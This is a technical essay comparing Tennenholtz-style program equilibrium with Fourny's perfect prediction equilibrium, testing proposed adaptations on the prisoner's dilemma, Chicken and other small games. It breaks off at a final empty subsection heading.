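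In this model, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs that the other player might have submitted. A transparency map determines which distribution it receives for each program the other player actually submits. Under full transparency, the distribution puts all its weight on the actual program. If the map gives the same distribution for every program, the players learn nothing and might as well choose actions directly. Under any transparency map, two players who submit constant programs are in equilibrium exactly when their actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so hiding or revealing code never removes those equilibria.

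The main theorem concerns cases where a player can change what a program does without changing what the other program sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit, every distribution it might receive, and every action, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action when it receives that distribution. If both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which neither player randomises lead to exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the base game.

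To prove this, suppose that one player's action in such a program equilibrium is not a best reply to the other's. That player can submit a program that looks the same but plays the best reply. The opponent's program cannot distinguish the two programs, so its action stays the same and the deviator gains, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. In the game with rows A and B, which has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, such a program equilibrium would therefore support no single outcome.

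Under full transparency, players cannot deviate in this way, because no two programs look the same. Testing a program on sample inputs gives less protection. If the actual game differs noticeably from the tests, a player can submit a program that passes every test but behaves differently in the game.

Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether revealing more code always allows more outcomes. Better information helps programs detect deviations, but it also changes their inputs and so may change what they do. An outcome supported under one map may not be supported under a more informative one.

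The paper tests the idea in the prisoner's dilemma with eight programs, including constant ones, DupocBot and CupodBot. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium in which the players randomise among programs, mutual cooperation occurs with probability 11/18, and each player gets 1.5 on average.

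To study which of these outcomes a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulate populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Under full transparency, every simulated population ends in full cooperation, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

When transparency is partial, programs need a rule for acting under uncertainty. Each program cooperates only if the distribution it receives assigns enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. The required probability measures the program's caution. The researchers measure transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the map removes. They use two kinds of signal, one that makes programs look similar if they behave alike and another that makes them look similar if their code is similar.

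When the required weight is 0.8 and the signals are about behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more transparency:

| Weight required before cooperating | Transparency needed, behaviour signals | Transparency needed, code signals |
|---|---|---|
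| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

These thresholds apply to eight particular programs in one game, and they depend on how the open question about proof lengths is settled. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that the uncertain proof searches fail. If those searches succeed, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but it no longer appears at a single threshold.

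## Why reading each other's code is not enough

Programs that can read each other's code in full can reach either mutual cooperation or mutual defection in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Perfect prediction allows only mutual cooperation, so it cannot be equivalent to reading code. Fourny attributes the difference to what would have happened if a player had chosen differently.

### Fourny's objection

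In the November 2019 version of *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny accepts that programs that read each other's code are transparent to each other. He considers this increasingly relevant because smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain such as Ethereum, can do this. But he sees a crucial difference from the PTE. Programs can punish each other if their texts differ, but nothing ensures that "the programs would also have been the same" if the players had picked a different strategy. He writes that perfect prediction would require the programs to be transparent to each other in all possible worlds, not only the actual one. He leaves open how to adapt program equilibrium to meet this requirement. A February 2020 revision of Fourny (2017) keeps both the objection and the open question.

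Elsewhere in the paper, Fourny is more optimistic about code reading. He writes that if AI systems making decisions on people's behalf know one another's code, perfect prediction becomes a better model than Nash's assumptions. The two passages are compatible only if access to code makes perfect prediction more plausible without guaranteeing it.

If both players submit the copy-matching program in the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate. Suppose the row player had instead submitted a program that always defects. According to Tennenholtz's definition, the column player would still have submitted the copy-matching program, which would have found a different text and defected. According to Hofstadter, she would have reasoned as the row player did and submitted a program that always defects. Both players would have defected in either case, so the two accounts differ only about which program she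 would have submitted. Fourny's objection must therefore concern her choice of program, since her action would have changed on either account.

### Transparent programs and transparent players

Fourny's demand for transparency in all possible worlds could apply to the programs or to the players who submit them. He does not distinguish the two, but his objection succeeds only if he means the players.

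Each possible world of the program game contains one program for each player. Under the rules, each program receives the texts of the others, whichever programs they are. Transparency between programs therefore already holds in every world, including those in which a player has deviated.

However well programs read each other's code, some pairs cannot both predict each other's actions correctly. Suppose one program does whatever it predicts the other will do, while the other does the opposite of what it predicts. No pair of actions makes both predictions correct. This example shows a limit on what programs can work out from each other's code, but Fourny's complaint is about which programs the players would have submitted.

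A player's strategy in the program game is a program. Necessary knowledge of strategies therefore means that all players know which programs everyone has submitted, even in worlds where someone has chosen differently. The rules do not provide this knowledge, because the players submit their programs simultaneously and only the programs read anything. To test for an equilibrium, Tennenholtz changes one player's program and assumes that the other player "sticks to" the original one. If the row player had submitted a different program, the column player's program would have received the new text, but the column player herself might not have known.

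Fourny begins his paper with the Betazoids, a telepathic people from *Star Trek*, who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because any change in one player's strategy instantly changes the other's. The programs in a program game are linked in a somewhat similar way, because each can read the other's code and respond to it. But the people who write them choose their programs independently, so if one person changes their program, the other person's program stays the same.

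This reading of the objection also fits Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, written six months before the November version, where he says that program equilibrium involves knowledge of strategies only in the actual world.

That is slightly too strong, because Tennenholtz's definition mentions only programs and payoffs. The column player might have known about a deviation and kept her program anyway, so the definition doesn't rule out necessary knowledge of strategies. But it does require her program to stay the same, which is compatible with such knowledge only if a rational player who knew about the deviation would still have submitted that program.

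A fairer test of program equilibrium is whether the player who did not deviate would have been rational. Mutual cooperation between copy-matching programs passes this test. If the row player switches to a program that always defects, the column player's program defects and gets her 1, and no other program could have got her more. The row player would have been irrational to deviate if he knew her program, because he would have got 1 instead of 2. But this problem is not specific to program equilibrium. The deviator's rationality causes trouble in every finite game without ties, which is why Fourny needs impossible worlds.

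### Is program equilibrium non-Nashian?

In May 2019, Fourny called the counterfactuals of program equilibrium "essentially Nashian", but in November he listed program equilibrium as "Non-Nashian, translucent". Tennenholtz points out that a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

Whether the other players' strategies stay fixed when one player deviates depends on what counts as a strategy. If strategies are actions, one player's switch from cooperating to defecting can change what the other does, as it can between translucent players. The firms in Halpern and Pass's example fear that their plans might leak, whereas a program's text always reaches the other program. If strategies are programs, the others' strategies stay fixed when one player deviates, which is how Fourny defines the Nashian approach.

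Fourny's treatment of correlated equilibrium suggests that the second view should decide the matter. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal before acting and follows a rule for which action to take after each signal. The signals may be correlated, and so may the actions. He still calls this equilibrium Nashian, because each player considers changing their own rule while the others' rules stay fixed. A program is also a rule, with the other program's text as its signal, so program equilibrium is Nashian by the same test.

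Unlike changing one's rule in a correlated equilibrium, changing one's program affects the signals that the other players receive. This is a good reason to call program equilibrium translucent, but it does not make program equilibrium non-Nashian by Fourny's test, which concerns how the rules change.

Fourny, commenting as Ghislain on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the two approaches by grammar instead. He associates Nashian game theory with the indicative, as in "A knows that B knows", and counterfactuals with "would have". But grammar does not separate them either, because in his paper he explains Nash equilibrium itself by saying that the other players would still have picked the same strategies.

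Other authors use program equilibrium to develop ideas they call non-Nashian. In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2020) applies the label to "Kantian equilibria", a class of morally motivated courses of action, and uses program equilibria to extend them to more games. But using program equilibrium to express a non-Nashian idea does not make program equilibrium itself non-Nashian. Fourny's description from May 2019 is more accurate for the programs, and the later label fits only the actions they produce.

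### Irrational punishment in Chicken

In Chicken, each driver gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Fourny uses the game to show that a PTE may not exist, but does not discuss the game's program equilibria.

Suppose both drivers submit the same program, which swerves if the other program's text matches its own and goes straight otherwise. Both swerve and get 2. A driver who submits anything else gets 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, because the other driver's program goes straight. Neither driver gains by deviating, so the programs are in equilibrium.

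Suppose the row driver had submitted a program that always goes straight. The column driver's program would have gone straight too, and she would have got 0 in the crash. A program that always swerves would have guaranteed her at least 1, whatever he had submitted. So either she didn't know his program or she was irrational to submit hers, and this is true under every closest-state function. Perfect prediction therefore fails in that world.

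A cleverer program would not solve the problem. If her program swerved against one that always goes straight, the row driver would get 3 by deviating, so the programs would no longer be in equilibrium. Randomising doesn't help either, if we treat the payoffs as amounts. If her program goes straight with probability q against his deviation, he gets 3(1 − q) on average and she gets 1 − q. Keeping his payoff to no more than 2 requires q to be at least 1/3, which leaves her with at most 2/3, less than the 1 she could have guaranteed herself.

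The equilibria in which only one driver swerves also depend on the threat of a crash. The driver who swerves gets 1, but could get 3 by submitting a program that always goes straight, unless the other program responds by going straight too. So each of the three outcomes that programs can support in Chicken relies on a punishment that no rational driver would knowingly choose. Fourny's elimination removes all three once the drivers can rule out a crash.

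Some punishments are rational. In Sulser's three-by-three game, the row player chooses D, E or F and the column player chooses A, B or C. Programs can support the PTE at (D, A), with payoffs (6, 8), as well as (F, B), with payoffs (8, 5), and (F, C), with payoffs (5, 6).

A player can always deviate to a constant program, so the other player's program must respond in a way that makes this unprofitable. For each outcome, the next table shows the constant deviation that leaves the other player with the lowest payoff when their program deters it, assuming that programs don't randomise.

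| Outcome | Deviation | Responses that deter it | Punisher's payoff | What the punisher could have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | Row always plays F | C | 6 | 6, the most available against F |
| (8, 5) | Column always plays C | D or E | 4 or 2 | 5, which F guarantees |
| (5, 6) | Row always plays D | B or C | 2 or 4 | 8, by playing A |

Only the PTE is supported by a punishment that the punisher would still choose after learning of the deviation. To support (8, 5), the row player's program must punish a deviation by accepting less than he could guarantee himself. The game's Nash equilibrium, (5, 6), is less clear-cut. To punish a deviation, the column player gives up 8 for at most 4, but she can guarantee herself only 3. Choosing C for a payoff of 4 is irrational only if the row player would have kept playing D had she switched to A.

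This pattern does not hold in every game. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not a PTE, but defecting against a program that always cooperates earns 3, the highest payoff in the game. Banning irrational responses to constant programs would therefore not remove mutual defection.

### The reply from commitment

A defender of program equilibrium can reply that players submit programs in order to commit themselves. Tennenholtz uses programs to give an exact meaning to conditional promises such as "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". Duclaux and colleagues describe programs as commitment devices whose inner workings the other players can see, and give company bylaws and government constitutions as possible examples. Di Giovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* also describes earlier work on program equilibrium as a study of conditional commitment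 between transparent agents.

On this view, the column driver made her choice when she submitted her program, so it does not matter that she would rather swerve once the row driver has deviated. The computer carries out her program, and her threat works only because she cannot withdraw it. If she could swerve at the last moment, the row driver could submit a program that always goes straight and get a payoff of 3.

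The defender can add that she chose well when she submitted the program. She expected the row driver to submit the same one, and against that program she could not have got more than 2. If her expectation is correct, her program never carries out the threat, so the threat does not reduce her payoff.

This is a good defence of program equilibrium, but Fourny's point still holds. In the world where they crash, the column driver counts as rational only because she was mistaken about what the row driver had submitted. Perfect prediction requires her to be rational and to know what the other driver submitted.

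Halpern and Pass's assumptions allow this. They require each player to believe that the others would be rational after a deviation, but not that the others would know about it. A driver may rationally go straight if she wrongly expects the other to swerve. Both drivers can therefore swerve in Halpern and Pass's theory, as in a program equilibrium. This is another reason to call program equilibrium translucent, and it shows how much weaker translucency is than perfect prediction.

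Fourny could respond that commitment only moves the question earlier, since nobody is bound before the programs are submitted. If the column driver knew then that the row driver was about to submit a program that always goes straight, she would submit one that swerves. A defender of program equilibrium can answer that the column driver doesn't know this, because the players submit their programs simultaneously. Both are right about the situations they describe. Tennenholtz's players know enough to be in equilibrium, while Fourny's would also have known if another player had deviated.

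The power to commit also doesn't determine which commitment the drivers should make. The row driver can commit to always going straight, and if the column driver expects this, her best choice is a program that swerves. That is an equilibrium too, and it gives him 3 and her 1.

### Why better code reading does not help

Even a defender who accepts every threat has to explain why bad equilibria remain. The simplest programs in Tennenholtz's language are constant programs, which name an action without looking at any other text. Duclaux and colleagues prove, for two players, that if constant programs are allowed, every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies of the original game is also the outcome of a program equilibrium. The proof is short and works for any number of players:

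1. Let σ be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and let each player i submit the program that always plays σᵢ.
2. Suppose player i switches to another program. The others' programs stay fixed, and because they are constant, they still play σ₋ᵢ.
3. If the new program plays τᵢ, player i gets uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ). This is no more than uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), because σ is a Nash equilibrium.
4. If the new program randomises, player i gets an average of such payoffs, which is no higher either.

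So no player can gain by switching, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

The proof does not depend on how well programs read each other. They might compare texts, search for proofs, run simulations or even consult an infallible oracle about what the other program will do. None of this makes a difference to someone whose opponent's program ignores everything it receives. Banning openly constant programs would not help much, because a programmer can easily write a program that reads the other's text and then disregards it.

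This argument, which Fourny does not give, supports a stronger conclusion than his objection that program equilibrium lacks a condition the PTE needs. The proof shows that no amount of transparency between programs can supply that condition, as long as players may submit constant programs and each deviates while the others' programs stay fixed. Perfect prediction rules out mutual defection, so an exact match between program equilibrium and the PTE would require dropping at least one of these two assumptions.

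The players' knowledge would make a difference. Suppose both have submitted programs that always defect. If the row player had submitted the copy-matching program instead, and the column player's program had stayed the same, both would still have defected and got 1. But if the column player had known about his switch, she could have done better by submitting the copy-matching program too. It cooperates only with a copy of itself, so she would have got 2, while any other program would have given her at most 1.

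If the column player would have known and responded in this way, the row player would also have got 2 by switching, so he was irrational to submit a program that always defects. Here, Fourny's phrase about the programs having "been the same" means that if the row player had submitted the copy-matching program, a rational column player who knew this would have submitted it too.

This argument resembles Fourny's case against mutual defection, but it avoids the step that a follower of Nash finds hardest to accept. In Fourny's version, the column player would have cooperated because the row player would otherwise have been irrational. Here she changes her program because doing so raises her payoff, given the program he has submitted. The argument still assumes that she would have known about his switch, which the program game doesn't guarantee.

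### Only the first round

Program equilibrium corresponds to the first round of Fourny's elimination. If programs are deterministic and can predict how a deviating program will act, they support exactly the individually rational outcomes. These outcomes form the surviving set S₁. If programs can hide random draws or can only compare texts, they may support fewer outcomes.

| Game | Outcomes in S₁ | Nash equilibria among them | PTE |
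|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Chicken | (2, 2), (3, 1), (1, 3) | (3, 1), (1, 3) | None |
| Sulser's game | (6, 8), (8, 5), (5, 6) | (5, 6) | (6, 8) |

Fourny obtains the same set at level 1 of his possible-worlds model, where players are rational and know the strategies but have not yet excluded any deviation, so they can appeal even to worlds where somebody would have been irrational. Program equilibrium is just as permissive, because a program may respond to a deviation with any punishment, however much it lowers the payoff of the player who submitted the program.

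The outcomes match, but the crash that deters a driver is possible only in the program game. In Fourny's model, the crash that deters a driver at level 1 belongs to level 0, where every world is logically impossible. In the program game, if a driver submitted a program that always goes straight, the computer would run both programs and the drivers would crash. A threat written into a program therefore has a more solid basis than the same threat at level 1, where nothing explains why the other driver would carry it out.

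In the second round, players can no longer appeal to outcomes that the first round has removed. Tennenholtz's definition has no such step. It holds the other players' programs fixed after a deviation, even if they produce an outcome that no rational player would have knowingly accepted.

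## How program equilibrium might be adapted

Fourny leaves the task of adapting program equilibrium to match perfect prediction exactly to future research. He has a practical interest in this because he expects smart contracts that interact under perfect prediction to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes, whereas programs in an ordinary equilibrium can be stuck in mutual defection.

A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no such adaptation. Some later work on the PTE concerns physics. *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (2021), for example, uses it for games in which players make decisions at different points in space and time. *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions* (2024) considers agents who, without reading code, perfectly predict the total that all the others will pledge, and compares their situation to Newcomb's problem.

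Recent work on program games does not assume perfect prediction either. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each player submits the program that maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs about the other's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, so two players who each expect the other to give way can both do badly. Duclaux and colleagues vary how much programs learn about each other, but they still test for equilibrium by changing one program while holding the other fixed.

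### Four tests

An exact match would support the PTE and nothing else in every finite game without ties. Four games from the earlier sections can serve as tests. The last column of the table lists the unwanted outcomes that deterministic programs can support if they can predict a deviator's action.

| Game | Outcome to keep | Outcomes to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
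| Chicken | None | (2, 2), (3, 1), (1, 3) |
| Sulser's three-by-three game | (6, 8) | (8, 5), (5, 6) |
| The two-by-two game with rows A and B | (1, 3) | (3, 2) |

In the last game, the row player chooses A or B and the column player chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are (1, 3) for A and Left, (3, 2) for A and Right, (2, 0) for B and Left, and (0, 1) for B and Right.

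Failing any of the four tests rules out an exact match, but passing them all does not establish one. For example, a computer that ignored the submitted programs and played the PTE would pass all four. A real adaptation should also explain the outcome in terms of what the players would have known and done.

### Running the elimination on programs

The most direct idea is to treat the program game as an ordinary game whose strategies are programs, and look for its PTE. Each pair of programs has the payoffs of the outcome it produces.

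This creates ties. In the prisoner's dilemma, countless pairs of programs lead to mutual cooperation, and the players are indifferent between them. Fourny's proof that at most one outcome survives depends on there being no ties, so it doesn't apply here.

We can still run the elimination to see what it leaves. Suppose each program can recognise particular texts and plays a default action against all others. No program can guarantee more than its default action does, because the other player can always write an unfamiliar program that plays the most harmful reply. So the first thresholds are the ordinary maximin payoffs.

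In the prisoner's dilemma, the first round leaves only the pairs of programs that both cooperate or both defect. The program that always cooperates now appears only in pairs that both cooperate, so it guarantees a payoff of 2 in the second round, and this removes all the pairs that defect. Later rounds change nothing. Many pairs remain, so strictly speaking there is no PTE, but all of them produce (2, 2).

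One could accept this and count surviving outcomes instead of surviving pairs. That also gives the right result for Chicken, because in the second round each driver can guarantee 3 with a program that always goes straight, and no pair of programs gives both drivers 3.

Sulser's game shows that ties are not the only problem. The first round leaves the pairs that produce (6, 8), (8, 5) or (5, 6). Now consider this program for the row player:

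```
if the other program's text is "play B":
    play F
otherwise:
    play E
```

Row E never gives the row player more than 3, which is below his first threshold of 5. The first round therefore removes every pair containing this program except its pair with "play B", which gives him 8. In the second round, the program seems to guarantee him 8. The column player can also guarantee 8 by always playing A. No outcome gives both players 8, so the elimination removes everything, including the PTE.

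The original elimination ignores E after the first round because E has no surviving outcomes. In the program game, the row player can include E in a program that still has one surviving outcome, and that outcome is very good. The same problem arises in the two-by-two game. A program that plays A against "play Right" and B against everything else seems to guarantee the row player 3, and always playing Left guarantees the column player 3.

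Fourny's remedy for ties, adding a little noise to the payoffs, does not help. In the prisoner's dilemma, the noise would determine which pair of programs survives, if any does. In Sulser's game, it would make no difference, since both thresholds would still be close to 8.

### Allowing only programs that check each other

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the program game because players may submit constant programs. Perhaps the rules should allow only programs that search for proofs about each other or simulate each other.

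Such a ban is easy to evade. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other program will cooperate. If k is 1, it finds no proof and always defects, so if both players submit this version, they are in an equilibrium of mutual defection. In Sulser's game, the same trick restores the Nash equilibrium at (5, 6). Setting a minimum value for k would not prevent this, because a programmer could write a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that 1 = 2.

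Simulation faces the same difficulty. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that can tell other programs apart only by simulating them. A constant program meets that condition because it doesn't tell other programs apart at all. The paper also keeps the usual test for equilibrium, in which one player changes program and the others do not.

The rules could instead list the permitted programs. Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. The list could contain only this program and a version that immediately defects with probability ε. In Chicken, the corresponding programs would immediately swerve or immediately go straight with probability ε. The next table gives a player's average payoff when ε is 0.1, treating payoffs as amounts.

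| Player's immediate action | Other's is to cooperate or swerve | Other's is to defect or go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 2 | 1.42 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 1.58 | 1 |
| Chicken: swerve | 2 | 1.45 |
| Chicken: go straight | 1.55 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better with the cooperative version whichever version the other player submits, because a program that mostly copies its opponent spreads any change in one player's behaviour to the other. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium, and this list of programs passes the first test.

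The same reasoning makes swerving better in Chicken, so both drivers swerve and get 2, which the PTE excludes. Proof-based programs have this problem too. If each driver's program swerves when it finds a proof that the other will swerve, and otherwise goes straight, then by Löb's theorem two copies of it both swerve. Neither driver can get more than 2 by deviating, so this is an equilibrium.

Limiting players to a list of programs would be hard to justify even if the list passed every test, because perfect prediction is an assumption about what players know and how they reason, not about what they are allowed to do. Fourny's players are free to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and they cooperate because defecting would be irrational. Banning the programs that defect reaches the same outcome without explaining why players would choose to cooperate.

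### Players who choose the same program

The copying programs link the players' actions, but each player still chooses a program independently. Following Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, we could also link the choices of program, so that if one player had submitted a different program, the other would have submitted that program too.

Fourny describes a thought experiment by Rich Shiffrin and colleagues in which one person makes the row player's decision, takes a drug that erases short-term memory, and then makes the column player's decision. If that person writes both players' programs using the same reasoning, a change in one program would plausibly have come with the same change in the other.

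Suppose the programs in a symmetric game are deterministic and cannot tell which player they are acting for. Two identical programs then take the same action, so the players only have to compare the diagonal outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, they choose a program that cooperates with its copy and get 2 each. In Chicken, they choose one that swerves against its copy and also get 2 each, so mirroring fails the second test.

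Fourny classifies superrationality as fully transparent, like the PTE. But mirroring lets a driver justify swerving by imagining a crash, which perfect prediction rules out.

Mirroring also depends on the programming language. It gives (2, 2) only if a program's instructions cannot depend on which player it acts for. Tennenholtz's shared program contains separate instructions for each player. If such programs are allowed, the row player in the prisoner's dilemma could choose a text that tells his own program to defect and the column player's to cooperate. If she would have submitted the same text, he would have got 3. She could use the same argument for the text with the roles reversed, so no text is rational for both to choose.

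That restriction makes little sense in the other two test games, where the players have different actions and different payoffs. If the shared text may give each player separate instructions, the players again disagree about which text is best. In Sulser's game, the row player would choose a text that leads to (8, 5), and the column player would choose one that leads to (6, 8).

Istrate's work on Kantian equilibria is the closest published attempt to extend this sort of reasoning with programs. He finds that these equilibria are hard to compute and to extend to general games, and warns that a practically relevant extension may not exist even with program equilibria. He aims to model moral behaviour, so he doesn't answer Fourny's question, but he faces a similar difficulty when the players' positions differ.

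### Programs that test what a player believes

The approaches so far change which programs players can submit or how their choices are linked. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* (Halpern and Moses, 2006) instead writes the comparison with other worlds into the program itself. In a knowledge-based program, a player's action depends explicitly on what the player knows or believes. One of the paper's examples is an instruction to send Ann a message if you don't know that she has received some information.

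Their program for games in normal form, called EQNF, works like this for player i:

```
for each strategy S:
    if i believes that
        i is about to play S, and
        no other strategy would give i a higher expected payoff:
            play S
```

The second condition is counterfactual. It means that if i's expected payoff is x, then for every other strategy S′, i's expected payoff would be at most x if i played S′. Halpern and Moses evaluate this at the closest alternative, where i plays S′ and everyone else plays the same strategy as before.

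A computer cannot run EQNF directly, because whether a belief is true, or even what a player believes, depends on how the game is likely to go. Halpern and Moses therefore ask which ordinary rules of behaviour agree with it:

1. Take a rule that specifies what each player does in each state of information, together with the players' probabilities for the initial states.
2. Work out all the ways the game could then go.
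3. Add the ways that the rule itself would never produce, so that every change of strategy has a closest alternative.
4. Evaluate the conditions in EQNF across this enlarged set.
5. The rule implements EQNF if it does what EQNF prescribes in every case that has positive probability.

The rule determines which beliefs are correct, and those beliefs determine whether the rule satisfies EQNF. One rule, several or none may satisfy it, which Halpern and Moses compare to the number of equilibria in a game.

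The same program yields different standard theories depending on the players' beliefs. If the players share the same initial probabilities and their strategies are statistically independent, EQNF characterises Nash equilibrium. Without independence, it characterises correlated equilibrium. If the players may start with different probabilities, it characterises the rationalizable strategies, which are best replies to beliefs that the other players also choose best replies.

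Halpern and Moses illustrate the difference with a game that has the same ranking of payoffs as Chicken, but with 3 and 4 in place of 2 and 3. If each player picks each action with equal probability, they are in a Nash equilibrium and each gets 2 on average. A trusted mediator can raise this average to 8/3 by picking one of the three outcomes other than the crash at random and privately telling each player what to do. Following this advice is a correlated equilibrium. In both equilibria, a player who considers switching assumes that the other's strategy would have stayed the same.

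EQNF therefore separates the closest-state function, which Fourny wants to change, from the rest of the theory. The next table shows which outcomes satisfy EQNF's conditions under three closest-state functions, for players who use pure strategies and know the outcome. The last row also needs two changes to EQNF, explained below.

| If a player switched, the others would have | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Sulser's game | Two-by-two game |
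|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept their strategies | (1, 1) | (3, 1), (1, 3) | (5, 6) | None |
| responded in any way at all | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (2, 2), (3, 1), (1, 3) | (6, 8), (8, 5), (5, 6) | (1, 3), (3, 2) |
| given the worst response that survives the previous round | (2, 2) | None | (6, 8) | (1, 3) |

With the original function, EQNF fails all four tests. If any response is allowed, it gives the surviving set S₁. The last row uses the closest-state function from Fourny's canonical model, in which a player who switches strategies drops one level and gets the worst of the new strategy's outcomes that have survived so far. Repeating this at successively higher levels gives the PTE if one exists. Chicken has no PTE, and no rule implements the changed program there, which fits Halpern and Moses's observation that a knowledge-based program may have no implementation.

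The first change to EQNF requires players to ignore switches they consider impossible. Otherwise EQNF would reject cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from level 3 upwards, because defecting would give a player 3, though only in an impossible world.

The second concerns what happens after a switch. Halpern and Moses require a rule to agree with EQNF only in cases with positive probability. A player who switches enters one of the cases added in step 3, where nothing requires anyone to follow EQNF. Necessary rationality requires players to be rational in those cases too.

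Fourny suggests a definition that would suit this purpose: an event is necessary if it happens in every world that the players can reach through logically possible deviations. He believes that his theorems would still hold under this definition, but he kept the simpler one, which covers every logically possible world, because it is closer to Dupuy's idea. With either definition, the changed EQNF still needs Fourny's levels to end repeated switching.

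The changed EQNF describes the reasoning of Fourny's players more directly than any restriction on code does, but it does not give them a program to submit. In Halpern and Moses's theorems for games in normal form, the rule that implements EQNF plays the strategy named in the player's initial state. Another program that read this rule would find only a constant program, without the reasoning behind it. So EQNF can express the beliefs that an adapted program game would need, but it cannot express how code could make them true.

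### Limiting punishments by level

Another approach is to keep ordinary programs but restrict how they may respond to a deviation. For example, a rule could let programs support an outcome at level k only with punishments that lead to outcomes supported at level k − 1. This rule is not a published proposal.

Let R₀ contain every outcome of the game. For each k from 1 upwards, an outcome σ belongs to Rₖ if it belongs to Rₖ₋₁ and meets the following condition for every player i and every other strategy τᵢ that still has an outcome in Rₖ₋₁: the other players have some response τ₋ᵢ such that

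(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) is in Rₖ₋₁, and uᵢ(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

In other words, the others can respond to each deviation so that the deviator is no better off, without reaching an outcome that an earlier level has ruled out. They need no response to a strategy whose outcomes have all been ruled out.

At level 1, this is ordinary program equilibrium for deterministic programs that can predict a deviator's action, since any punishment is allowed. At later levels, the rule gives the same sets as Fourny's elimination, which a short induction shows:

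1. R₀ and S₀ both contain every outcome, so they are equal.
2. Suppose that Rₖ₋₁ = Sₖ₋₁, and take an outcome σ in Rₖ. For each other strategy with an outcome in Sₖ₋₁, player i's worst payoff among those outcomes is at most uᵢ(σ), because some permitted punishment gives i no more than that.
3. The same is true of the strategy that i plays in σ, because σ itself is in Sₖ₋₁. So uᵢ(σ) is at least as high as the best of these worst payoffs, which is i's threshold. This holds for every player, so σ is in Sₖ.
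4. Conversely, take an outcome σ in Sₖ. It is also in Sₖ₋₁, because eliminated outcomes never return, and it gives every player at least the threshold.
5. For any other strategy of player i that has an outcome in Sₖ₋₁, the worst of those outcomes gives i at most the threshold. The others can use that outcome as the punishment, so σ is in Rₖ.

Therefore Rₖ = Sₖ at every level. If one of these sets is empty, all later ones are empty too.

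In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pass at level 1. Mutual defection passes because programs can respond to a player who switches to cooperation by continuing to defect, which gives that player 0 instead of 1. Level 1 rules out the outcomes in which only one player cooperates, so at level 2 the only permitted response to cooperation is cooperation. Switching to cooperation would then give a player 2 instead of 1, so mutual defection fails. Mutual cooperation still passes, because programs can respond to defection with defection. At level 3, only mutual cooperation remains.

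In Chicken, level 1 removes only the crash, since either driver could have got at least 1 by swerving. At level 2, the only permitted response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, so going straight guarantees 3. In each of the three remaining outcomes, at least one driver swerves and gets less than 3. Programs cannot deter that driver from going straight instead, so level 2 removes all three outcomes.

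The other two tests also give the right results. In Sulser's game, the column player can leave (8, 5) by playing A, and the row player can leave (5, 6) by playing D. The only permitted result in both cases is (6, 8), which makes the deviator better off. In the two-by-two game, the column player can leave (3, 2) by playing Left, and the only permitted result is (1, 3), which raises her payoff from 2 to 3.

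The rule passes all four tests because it restates Fourny's elimination in terms of punishments. It therefore helps show what program equilibrium lacks, but it is not independent evidence that programs can achieve perfect prediction.

#### Writing the programs

The rule assumes that programs can determine which action a deviator takes. Real programs may not be able to do this without running each other in an infinite loop.

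For some games, a search for proofs is enough. In Sulser's game, the row player's program can play D if it finds a proof that the column player's program plays A, and otherwise play F. The column player's program can play A if it finds a proof that the row player's program plays D, and otherwise play C. By Löb's theorem, both find their proofs if their searches are long enough, and the outcome is (6, 8). A deviating row player gets at most 5 against C, and a deviating column player gets at most 6 against F, so neither gains by deviating, even if the other program cannot determine what the deviator will play.

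The same construction supports the PTE in any two-player game where it gives both players at least their minmax payoffs without randomisation. Each program then needs just one punishment, which works against every deviation. (That punishment may still break the level rule in some games, so supporting the PTE is not the same as obeying the rule.)

In the two-by-two game, the row player gets less than his minmax payoff at the PTE, so no single punishment deters him. The column player's program has to respond differently to A and B, and the row player can gain by submitting a program whose action is hard to prove. Simulation solves this problem here because only the column player's program needs to run the other player's.

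In a game where the PTE left both players below their minmax payoffs, each program would have to determine the other's action before it could choose the right response. Letting each program act with a small probability without checking the other, as Oesterheld does, would remove this circularity, but the programs would then sometimes take the wrong action. The level rule doesn't include a way to avoid this.

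#### A reason to respect the levels

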